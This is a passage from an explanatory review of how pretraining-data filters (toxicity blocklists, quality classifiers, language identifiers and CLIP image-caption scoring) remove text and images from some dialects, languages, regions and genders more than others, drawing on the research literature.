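The main argument for toxicity filters is that they make language models less likely to produce toxic text. Welbl and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. They had each model continue the same prompts 25 times each. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one continuation would score above 0.5 for toxicity was 44 percent for the model trained on all of C4 and 17 percent for the model trained on the most strictly filtered version. With toxic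 prompts, it fell from 87 to 41 percent.

Perspective both filtered the data and scored the results, so the improvement could partly reflect its biases. But human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. When the prompts were tweets in AAL, the average human toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For White-aligned tweets, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With only 100 samples in each condition, the difference between the dialects may be due to chance, but people who write in AAL seem to have benefited at least as much from the reduction in toxicity.

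Filters can also remove demeaning text about the groups they affect. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAL rated texts with AAL features from versions of C4 with and without the blocklist applied. They judged fewer of the texts from the filtered version to be stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce. AAL speakers might therefore not want a model to learn from much of the text that the blocklist deleted.

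The three raters still judged 24.5 percent of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9 percent to be inappropriate. Many contained listed words that the blocklist had missed because they were written with asterisks or altered spellings. However, the raters barely agreed on which texts were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes. Their kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, which is no better than chance. The percentages therefore reflect three people's differing views more than the amount of stereotyped text in C4.

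The same raters thought 51 percent of the filtered C4 texts with AAL features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and others were corporate posts imitating AAL. Deleting such texts lowers the measured share of AAL without removing anything an AAL speaker wrote.

### What filtering costs

Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering the training data worsened a model's predictions. They used *loss*, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. The strictest filter raised loss by 7 percent on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34 percent on those most likely to be. Overall, the model trained on the filtered data predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on all of C4.

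Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on this text. The original model was already worse at predicting AAL tweets than White-aligned ones, and filtering widened the gap.

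A small difference in loss can matter because loss is an average over every token. If filtering makes a model 100 times less likely to produce a particular 500-token article about a woman's career, the model's loss per token on that article rises by only ln(100) ÷ 500, or about 0.009. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap in loss between groups doesn't prove that a model treats them alike.

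They compared the filtered models with one trained on all of C4, not with one trained on a random subset of the same size, so some of the damage could come from having less data of every kind. Reduced exposure to AAL is still a plausible cause. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a related problem with other ways of making models less toxic, including further training on non-toxic text. The models became worse at continuing text in AAL. The paper traces this to biased labels in the toxicity data and argues that people who use AAL may then have to change how they write to get good results.

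Filtering abuse out of training data may also make a model worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered both C4 and the Pile, another large text collection, for toxicity. Models trained on either filtered dataset produced less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, fell modestly from 0.78 to 0.73. This matters to the groups that receive the most abuse if developers use such models for moderation.

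After strict filtering, further improvements in the automatic scores may mean little, because human raters judged most of the filtered models' high-scoring output to be harmless. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Developers who tightened the filter again to lower these scores could remove more harmless text about gay people without making the model any less abusive.

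A looser threshold can reduce the loss of harmless text. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Perspective removed about 0.1 percent of mentions from every group at a threshold of 0.8, while Welbl and colleagues lost 78 percent of their documents at 0.05. The first study scored sentences and the second scored whole documents, but the stricter filter clearly risked removing far more harmless text.

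Developers can also leave more of the toxic text in the data and correct the model afterwards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training data. Without correction, the models became more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models' internal activity away from toxic output, those trained with up to 10 percent 4chan data ended up less toxic than those trained on clean data. Prompting the models to avoid toxicity also worked better after training on 4chan posts. These results weaken the case for removing every doubtful page before training, although the experiment did not compare demographic groups, and adding 4chan posts is not the same as keeping AAL blog posts that a filter has misjudged.

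## Filters for text quality and language

Toxicity filters usually remove a small part of a dataset, but quality filters can remove most of it. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web pages, contains about 15 trillion tokens. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only the pages that a model rates as educational. *GneissWeb* (2025) puts its size at 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of FineWeb. When a filter is this strict, even a modest gap in average scores between groups can cause a large difference in the share of each group's text that is kept.

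### How filters measure quality

Quality has no agreed definition, so developers measure something they expect to correlate with it. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI measured resemblance to a *reference corpus*, a collection of texts chosen as good examples. The corpus contained Wikipedia articles, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish these from random pages in Common Crawl. A page's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference corpus.

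Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a score measures. If the classifier is perfect and learns from equal numbers of texts of each kind, then:

**score = frequency in the reference corpus ÷ (frequency in the reference corpus + frequency on the web)**

Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 reference texts and four of every 1,000 web pages. The classifier would give a page judged on that phrase alone a score of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the phrase appeared in fewer than one of every 1,000 web pages, the score would be above 0.5. The classifier therefore penalises anything that is more common on the web than in the reference corpus, which can include the dialect of people who write many web pages but few books or encyclopaedia articles.

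Another approach measures how poorly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the words on a page, usually as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, the model predicts each word as well as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. If the writer changes one word in ten to a dialect spelling that the model rates 1,000 times less likely, perplexity rises to about 200, even if the other words remain equally predictable.

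Rule-based filters do not assess meaning. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model require a page to have 50 to 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. More than 80 percent of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules limit symbols and repetition. Together, the rules favour continuous prose over captions, price lists and tables.

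*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a newer model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, summarises how that dataset was filtered. Meta's language model Llama 3 rated the educational value of 450,000 pages from 0 to 5. A much smaller model, practical to run on the whole dataset, learned to predict these ratings, and FineWeb-Edu's developers kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3.

The ratings depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by about 0.4 points. Depending on the classifier, rewriting moved 5 to 7 percent of the pages from a score of 2 or less to one that passed a threshold of 3. The rewriting was automatic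 and probably introduced some errors, so these figures are approximate. They still suggest that people who write informally have some pages filtered out that would have passed in a more encyclopaedic style.

The language model's ratings may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave master's students the same rating instructions for 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's.

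### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested whose writing a quality filter scores highly. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to school records, census data and election results. They then scored the articles with a filter rebuilt from OpenAI's description of the one used for GPT-3.

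Schools in areas with more expensive homes and more college graduates had higher average scores, while schools in more rural or more Republican counties had lower ones. These factors overlap, so a regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, doubling local home values was associated with a score 1.0 point higher, and doubling the number of students with a score 0.6 points higher. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees was associated with a 1-point increase. Schools in fully rural counties scored 6.9 points lower than schools in fully urban ones.

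The effects are individually modest but add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, where a typical home costs $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees. Another has 250 students and is in a county that is 80 percent rural, where a typical home costs $100,000 and 15 percent of adults have degrees. The regression predicts a score about 13 points higher for the first school. However, the measured factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and they describe the area around a school rather than the students who wrote the articles.

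Topic had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those without, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The comparison between schools did not adjust for topic or length, so part of the gap may come from what students in different places write about. The scores also don't show how much text each school would lose, because OpenAI sampled pages with a probability that depended on their scores rather than using a fixed threshold.

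The reference corpus, which was based on Reddit links, helps to explain these preferences. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. In a public copy of the corpus, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the largest sources included British and American news organisations. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population but 17 percent of newsroom staff.

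A defender of the filter could answer that better-funded schools produce better journalism. Gururangan and colleagues did not have people grade the school articles, but they did compare the filter's scores with other judgements of quality:

- About 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had no significant difference in scores.
- For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
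- Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and also lower than a collection of self-published novels.

The Pulitzer result is the least damaging because the filter was not designed to find good poetry. The exam result is harder to defend because the filter mostly sorted the essays by subject, even though they were all the same kind of writing. A gap in filter scores between rich and poor schools is therefore weak evidence that the richer schools wrote better articles.

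### Topics, occupations and regions

Lucy and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites. They grouped the sites into 50 topics using the "about me" pages and, where a site belonged to an individual, extracted the owner's occupation or other role. They then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it: five quality models, the Gopher rules and four programs that identify English.

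The table covers the quality models and shows which topics and roles have the highest retention rates when a filter keeps only the top-scoring 10 percent of pages, and which have the highest removal rates when it removes only the lowest-scoring 10 percent. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic or role, every rate would be 10 percent.

| What the filter compares pages with | Topic most kept | Topic most removed | Role most kept | Role most removed |
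|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia, by classifier | University research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
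| Wikipedia, by perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |

The subjects a filter favours depend on its reference corpus. Filters based on Reddit links favour software and games, while those based on Wikipedia favour science and the arts. The scoring method also affects which topics score well. Two of the filters used only Wikipedia as their reference, but the correlation between their average scores for the 50 topics was just 0.38.

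These preferences affect groups because people in different occupations write about different things. All five models gave slightly higher scores to more socially prestigious roles, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Salary was clearly related only to the results of the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules, which removed fewer pages by people in better-paid occupations.

The Gopher rules removed 47 percent of pages from women's fashion sites and 19 percent from law sites. Much of this was due to the minimum length rule, which a third of the fashion pages failed. Many low-scoring pages listed products and probably relied on pictures, which extraction removes. Such pages may contain little for a language model to learn from, so the high removal rate is not necessarily a fault.

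The GPT-3-style filter raised individuals' share from 25 to 37 percent when it kept the top tenth of pages. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would instead favour organisations, which can pay editors, over individuals, who may write more informally. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to online shops. The researchers also unexpectedly found no reliable link between a country's economic output and its filter scores.

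Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, but the GPT-3-style filter seems to have done so mainly because of the pages' subject and length. A regression that adjusts for both, and for whether the site belonged to an individual, implies that American websites scored about 0.06 standard deviations lower than Asian or African ones.

### English that language filters reject

The gap in language identification remains after adjusting for topic. In a regression with the same adjustments, British pages score about 0.26 standard deviations higher than Asian pages on fastText's English score. Asia had the lowest adjusted scores of any continent on all four language identification programs.

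The largest gap Lucy and colleagues report is for a program called CLD2, which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Its cutoff removed only about 5 percent of pages overall, so this gap may change the dataset less than it seems to.

The researchers read paragraphs that the programs had labelled as non-English. Some were in English but had been mislabelled because they contained unfamiliar names of people, products or places. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or gave the same text in translation. Pipelines usually score a page as a whole, so if a hotel in Osaka puts Japanese and English descriptions on the same page, the filter can remove both.

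The study probably understates these losses because it included only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English. The lowest tenth of those pages scored below 0.68. FineWeb and RefinedWeb use a threshold of 0.65, so they would discard somewhat less than a tenth of the pages that LLaMA's threshold of 0.5 let through. Developers who want to keep more of this English could score each paragraph separately and remove only the parts in other languages.

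Language filters can also reject dialects. *Data Caricatures* found that some filters, including language filters, gave lower scores to AAL than to White-aligned English.

### African American Language in twelve text collections

*Data Caricatures* also counted AAL documents in twelve collections of training text. It used the same error-prone dialect classifier as for C4, so its figures are rough. The table shows five of the collections.

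| Collection | Main filters | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Few | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Language and rules | 0.12% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Language and rules, then a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | Language and rules | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | As FineWeb, then educational value | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from a sample and has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. Differences between collections can also reflect when and how their developers gathered the pages. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make the best comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb. If the two figures are right, the educational filter kept AAL documents at about a thirtieth of the rate at which it kept documents overall.

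Some of that loss is to be expected, because many of the documents that the dialect classifier labels as AAL are song lyrics or lists of search terms and artists' names, which few people would call educational. But the filter would also remove ordinary conversation in AAL, and a model trained only on the remaining text would have almost no examples of it.

*Data Caricatures* describes African American Language (AAL) as under-represented in all twelve collections relative to the US population. This is a high standard to meet, because the collections include English from other countries and AAL speakers may often write online in mainstream English.

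The researchers ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on AAL documents from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents a lower average score. The study did not apply each filter's threshold, so it does not show how many documents the filters would remove. The AAL documents were about a third shorter. Longer texts scored higher in the studies by Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al., so length may explain part of the gap.

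Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. This is surprising because Wikipedia is mostly in mainstream English. Subject matter may explain it. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier favoured pages about music and film, and the AAL documents in C4 whose sources could be classified came mostly from entertainment sites. The classifiers may have been responding to the names of rappers and albums despite the dialect. If so, they would favour AAL less on other subjects.

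The researchers then compared three kinds of AAL text, and 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above both song lyrics and tweets. Since such transcripts are rare on the web, *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share more than the filters do. The scarcity of AAL in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, supports this. But a strict filter can still remove most of the AAL that the sources provide, as FineWeb-Edu shows. Developers who added conversation transcripts would need to check that later steps did not remove them.

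### Do better benchmark scores justify a quality filter?

The main argument for quality filters is that models trained on filtered text usually score higher on *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on web text filtered with several reference corpora, and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. A filter that improves a model's answers for everyone who asks about science may be worth some loss of variety.

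However, a filter that raises scores has not necessarily selected better text in general. In the same experiments, strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the reference texts. For two of the reference corpora, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted those texts less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier's quality score is close to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

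The best results on ARC-Easy came from using ARC-Easy's own questions as the reference corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) generalises this approach, ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The resulting models did very well on those benchmarks but lost broader abilities. The paper points out that developers already pursue the same goal indirectly when they keep adjusting a filter until benchmark scores rise.

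The benchmarks contain little of the language used by the groups whose text the filters remove. *Data Caricatures* notes that popular benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to include AAL. A filter could remove all AAL from the training data without lowering the benchmark scores, so the scores cannot show whether the removal did any harm.

AAL speakers might still benefit from a model that has seen little AAL if it is better overall, but the evidence on this is indirect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same mathematics, logic and planning problems in AAL and in Standard American English. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less well in AAL. Yang also measured how different texts would change a model's parameters during training. The AAL and standard versions of the same problem produced less similar changes than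 two unrelated documents in standard English. More text in standard English may therefore be a poor substitute for the AAL that filters remove. But Yang did not compare models trained with and without a quality filter, so the study does not show how much of the gap comes from filtering.

The benefit of filtering also depends on how much computing power developers have. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool with several filtered versions, one of which kept only 13 percent of the data. Given enough training, the model trained on the unfiltered pool outperformed all the others. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Gao in which heavy use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at downstream tasks. Developers with little computing power still have good reason to filter, since they can train on only part of the pool anyway, but the case is weaker for those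 who can train on most of it.

Developers who compare a filter with looser alternatives could make the test fairer by adding parallel questions in both dialects, like those Yang used.

### Quality filters in other languages

Filters designed for English can fail in other languages. *Fanar* (2025), a report on a set of Arabic AI models, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of C4's rules. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier did not transfer to Portuguese, so the team trained its own to recognise educational and scientific text. The team avoided asking a language model to rate "quality" in general, because the term was too vague to produce consistent ratings.

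Fanar's developers also trained an Arabic classifier on a language model's ratings and removed pages rated 0 or 1, a much looser standard than FineWeb-Edu's. They then removed the 5 percent of text with the highest perplexity from each dataset. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) labels Romanian pages by topic and format as well as educational value. Filtering by these labels improved benchmark scores, so the main defence of quality filters has some support outside English. The topic labels can also show which subjects a filter removes.

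Most languages have no quality classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes two of the main multilingual projects. FineWeb2-HQ has separate classifiers for 20 languages, whereas the FineWeb2 dataset covers more than 1,000. MuRating covers 17 languages with one classifier, using machine translation and the combined scores of English classifiers. This saves work but applies English-language ideas of quality to text in the other languages.

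A shared classifier can also favor the conventions of school and university writing. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives the example of a French essay on poetry, with sections marked "Introduction" and "Thèse". A classifier trained only on French did not rank it highly, but one trained on many languages did. The paper presents this as an improvement and suggests that the multilingual classifier had learned academic markers common to many languages. A classifier that relies on such markers could also rank good writing lower when it lacks them.

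A filter that uses one threshold for every language can remove more text from some languages than from others. *propella-1* (2026) examined pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish that had all gone through FineWeb2's pipeline. Commercial content varied considerably between languages, while educational value varied less. The paper attributes the differences mainly to what people publish in each language, and recommends a separate threshold for each. Developers could set these thresholds to keep the same fraction of each language's text, which would preserve the languages' shares of the data.

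## Filters that match images to captions

Models that recognise or generate images usually learn from pictures with captions, and web captions are often poor. Most come from *alt text*, a description that a website attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which 22.1 percent of images had no alt text and 10.9 percent of the rest had useless descriptions such as "blank". Website owners also write alt text to attract search engines. Developers therefore often use CLIP to find and remove pairs whose caption doesn't describe the picture.

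### How CLIP filtering works

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with English captions. Training raised the similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and lowered the similarity between the image and other captions. To score a pair, a program calculates the cosine similarity of its two embeddings. It multiplies the first number in one embedding by the first in the other, does the same for every later position, and adds up the results:

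**cosine similarity = sum of the products ÷ (length of image embedding × length of caption embedding)**

An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose an image's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5. A caption with the embedding (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and a caption with the embedding (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

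LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways to select image-caption data, keeps the top 30 percent. That corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a fixed threshold of 0.28 would be much stricter with the larger version. CLIP is still used for filtering. *Sapiens2* (2026), a report on vision models for images of people, lists CLIP features among the filters that cut about 4 billion web images to 1 billion.

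A high CLIP score means that an image and its caption resemble the matched pairs in CLIP's training data, which doesn't guarantee that the caption is good. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared CLIP scores with human ratings of computer-generated images meant to represent different countries, and found a correlation of only 0.42. As image models edited the pictures over several steps, human ratings fell by 44 percent on average, while CLIP scores rose slightly.

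Developers then train new models on the pairs that CLIP selected, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion and new versions of CLIP. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, give "yalı", a style of Turkish waterside house, as an example of a concept missing from the highest-scoring English pairs. If CLIP gives a photograph captioned "yalı" a low score because it saw few Turkish captions in training, the filter removes the photograph. The next model has less chance to learn the word. If developers use that model as a filter, it may remove such photographs again.

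Hong and colleagues suspect that CLIP filtering partly reproduces the make-up of CLIP's own training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so outsiders can't check.

### What the filter removed from DataComp

Hong and colleagues audited the smallest version of DataComp's pool, which has 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter kept 3.84 million of them. DataComp's developers had already removed pairs that their classifiers flagged as sexual or toxic, so the audit does not cover those pairs.

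The researchers used proxy labels. They searched captions for words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, but dropped "black" and "white" because these mostly described clothes. A program identified the language of 100,000 captions. They used country endings in web addresses as a proxy for geography and, for about 770,000 image-caption pairs, the location of the website's server.

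The filter kept a much smaller share of captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" than of captions that mentioned other identities. C4's blocklist had a similar effect on text, but OpenAI did not train CLIP to detect offensive words. One possible reason is that sexual orientation is rarely visible in a picture, so mentioning it does little to make the caption match the image. Language may also matter, because "homosexual" and "bisexual" are also Spanish words and the search was not limited to English captions. Hong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

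The filter kept 48 percent of pairs with English captions, which implies that it kept only about 20 percent of pairs with captions in other languages. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest rates, perhaps because they share many words with English.

The country endings with the highest retention rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. Server locations showed a similar pattern, although a website's server and owner can be in different countries. Limiting the comparison to English captions reduced the geographical gap but did not remove it.

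### Exclusion amplification

Exclusion amplification occurs when a filter keeps a smaller share of a group that was already smaller. Hong and colleagues' main example is gender. As calculated earlier, the filter kept faces that Amazon's service labelled male at about 1.15 times the rate of those it labelled female, so the female-labelled share fell from 41.3 to 37.9 percent.

The researchers checked this with a second set of labels. They cropped each face, embedded it with CLIP and found the seven closest faces in a database of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race. They counted a face only if all seven neighbours had the same gender. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 female-labelled faces (24.9 percent) and 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6 percent). It therefore kept male-labelled faces at 1.11 times the rate of female-labelled ones, which raised the ratio of male to female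 faces from 1.26 to 1.39. The gap of 2.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.3 points at this sample size, so it is fairly certain that the filter favoured male-labelled faces, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The two checks are not independent, because they use the same photographs and their labels agreed 95.4 percent of the time. They may also share errors. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) tested several gender detectors, including one based on CLIP, on generated images and found that all of them were more accurate on males. If the labels in the audit had the same fault, some women would have been labelled male. This would exaggerate men's initial majority but probably make the gap in retention rates look smaller than it was.

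The overall figures for gender also combine opposite patterns by age. Among people labelled as under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and the filter kept them at a higher rate. The reverse was true above that age, so older women lost the most relative to men of their age. Both patterns fit exclusion amplification.

The results for race do not fit this pattern. The filter removed Asian-labelled faces most often, followed by White-labelled, Latino-labelled and Black-labelled ones. Under the pattern, White-labelled faces would have been kept most often, because they made up 66.8 percent of the sample. The filter kept 35 percent of faces labelled as Black men and 29 percent of those labelled as Black women. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. In a test on 160 faces of known race, the labelling method was right 90.6 percent of the time overall but only 65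 percent of the time for Latino women.

Captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious occupations were slightly more likely to be removed, although Hong and colleagues consider the effect too small to mean much.

### Bias in the score and differences in captioning

CLIP's scores could explain part of the gender gap. *DebFilter* (2026) scored generated images of people in various occupations against different descriptions. Images of men tended to score highest with a description that didn't mention gender, while images altered to show women scored higher when the description specified their gender, as in "a female sheriff". An earlier study, cited in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), used CLIP to search a standard set of photographs without specifying a gender, and about 64% of the results showed men.

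If real photographs behave the same way, a picture of a female sheriff captioned "sheriff" is more likely to fail the filter than one captioned "woman sheriff". This would help explain why the filter kept a much higher share of the captions that mention women than of the pictures that show women's faces.

However, Hong and colleagues caution that pictures of different groups may come from websites with different captioning habits. They could not measure these habits across the whole pool, but retention rates varied greatly by type of website. Stock-photo sites, which need accurate captions to sell their pictures, had the highest rate, 20 percentage points above the next category.

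A modest difference in where two groups' pictures come from could produce a gap as large as the one for gender. Suppose the filter keeps 70 percent of stock photos and 25 percent of other pictures, regardless of who is in them. If stock photos make up 20 percent of one group's pictures and 10 percent of the other's, the filter keeps 34 percent of the first group's pictures and 29.5 percent of the second's.

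### Effects of keeping only English captions

Many developers keep only pairs with English captions, and CLIP filtering also raises their share of a dataset. To test how this affects the trained model, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024, *No Filter*) trained CLIP-style models on three versions of a Google web collection: the English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and the same multilingual pairs with every caption translated into English. They trained three models on each version, each for 10 billion examples.

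The table gives average accuracy in percent. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from 63 countries, and GeoDE contains photographs of common objects from six world regions. ImageNet and COCO are popular benchmarks made up mostly of Western images.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
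| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right COCO caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only models did best on the two Western benchmarks, ImageNet and COCO, and worst on the other three tests. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the language filter had improved the model. One English-only model identified the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. The other models' gains on household and common objects were small, though, and for models trained on untranslated captions they were within the variation between runs. The test labels were in English, which probably helped the models trained on translated captions.

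Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of objects from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4 percent from homes with more than $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points.

Pouget and colleagues found that developers can avoid most of the trade-off by training on the translated data first and English pairs second. A model that spent the first five-sixths of its training on the translated data and the rest on English pairs scored 70.3 percent on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only models, and 45.9 percent on landmarks, about 2 points better than those models. The reverse order combined the two strengths less well.

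After an image-caption filter trained on many languages removed about 60 percent of the pairs, the translated data still gave better results on household objects and landmarks, but made almost no difference on GeoDE.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the order of the pipeline by translating captions before filtering them. Only about a third of the pairs in their pool of 128 million had English captions, but these pairs dominated the top-scoring data before translation. After translation, pairs originally in other languages made up most of the top-scoring data. When the researchers kept the top 30 percent in each case, translating first raised average accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points and accuracy on African images by 5.5 points.

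Translating the captions before filtering helped because it changed which images passed the filter, not because the wording was better. When the researchers filtered the original captions first and then translated the ones that remained, accuracy fell.

In these experiments, ImageNet accuracy also improved, from 31.6 to 32.9 percent in the main comparison, so there was no trade-off between Western and other images. The smaller pool may explain the difference from Pouget and colleagues' results. Limiting the pool to English left 16 million pairs in the best filtered set, compared with 25.6 million from all languages, so good pairs in other languages were more valuable.

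### Effects of CLIP filtering within English

These studies don't show whether CLIP filtering does any harm beyond favouring English. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test by comparing 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP with 5 billion English pairs that had not gone through a quality filter. Since the sets match in size and language, neither factor can explain the difference in results. The table gives error rates in percent.

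| Test | Unfiltered English | CLIP-filtered English |
|---|---|---|
| Western benchmarks, average | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Dollar Street objects | 49.4 | 51.4 |
| Dollar Street, lowest incomes | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Dollar Street, highest incomes | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Landmarks | 44.2 | 46.4 |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photograph | 68.9 | 78.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP filtering improves results on Western benchmarks at the expense of cultural diversity. With filtering, the average error on six cultural tests rose from 49.5 to 55.0 percent. Most of that rise comes from three tests in which the model must identify where a photograph was taken after seeing a few examples from each place. Few users need a model to do this, but the result suggests the model learned less from the filtered data about how places differ. On the other three tests, which involve recognising objects and landmarks,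 errors rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

The filter raised errors more for the richest homes than for the poorest, which narrowed the income gap from 32.7 to 30.1 points. On GeoDE, it raised errors in every region, including Europe, and least in Africa. The wider income gap that Pouget and colleagues found therefore seems to come from discarding data in other languages, and CLIP filtering within English did not add to it. Wang and colleagues report only one model for each dataset, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

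The effect on gender is also hard to predict from the number of faces the filter keeps. Wang and colleagues asked each model to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female" and measured how far the results were from an even split. The difference was 31.0 points with unfiltered data, 14.1 points with CLIP-filtered data, and 35.5 points with data from a second filter, which they had trained on their own web data. CLIP filtering may therefore reduce women's share of the faces in a dataset and still produce a model with less of this bias.

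## Exclusion of incomplete records

Datasets in table form, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, often lose people because a cell in their row is blank. Many learning methods can't handle blanks, so developers delete every row that has one, which statisticians call *complete-case analysis*. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) notes that most libraries used in fairness research do the same. If 20 columns each have 3 percent of their values missing, independently of each other, only about 54 percent of the rows remain after deletion.

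### Why some people have complete records

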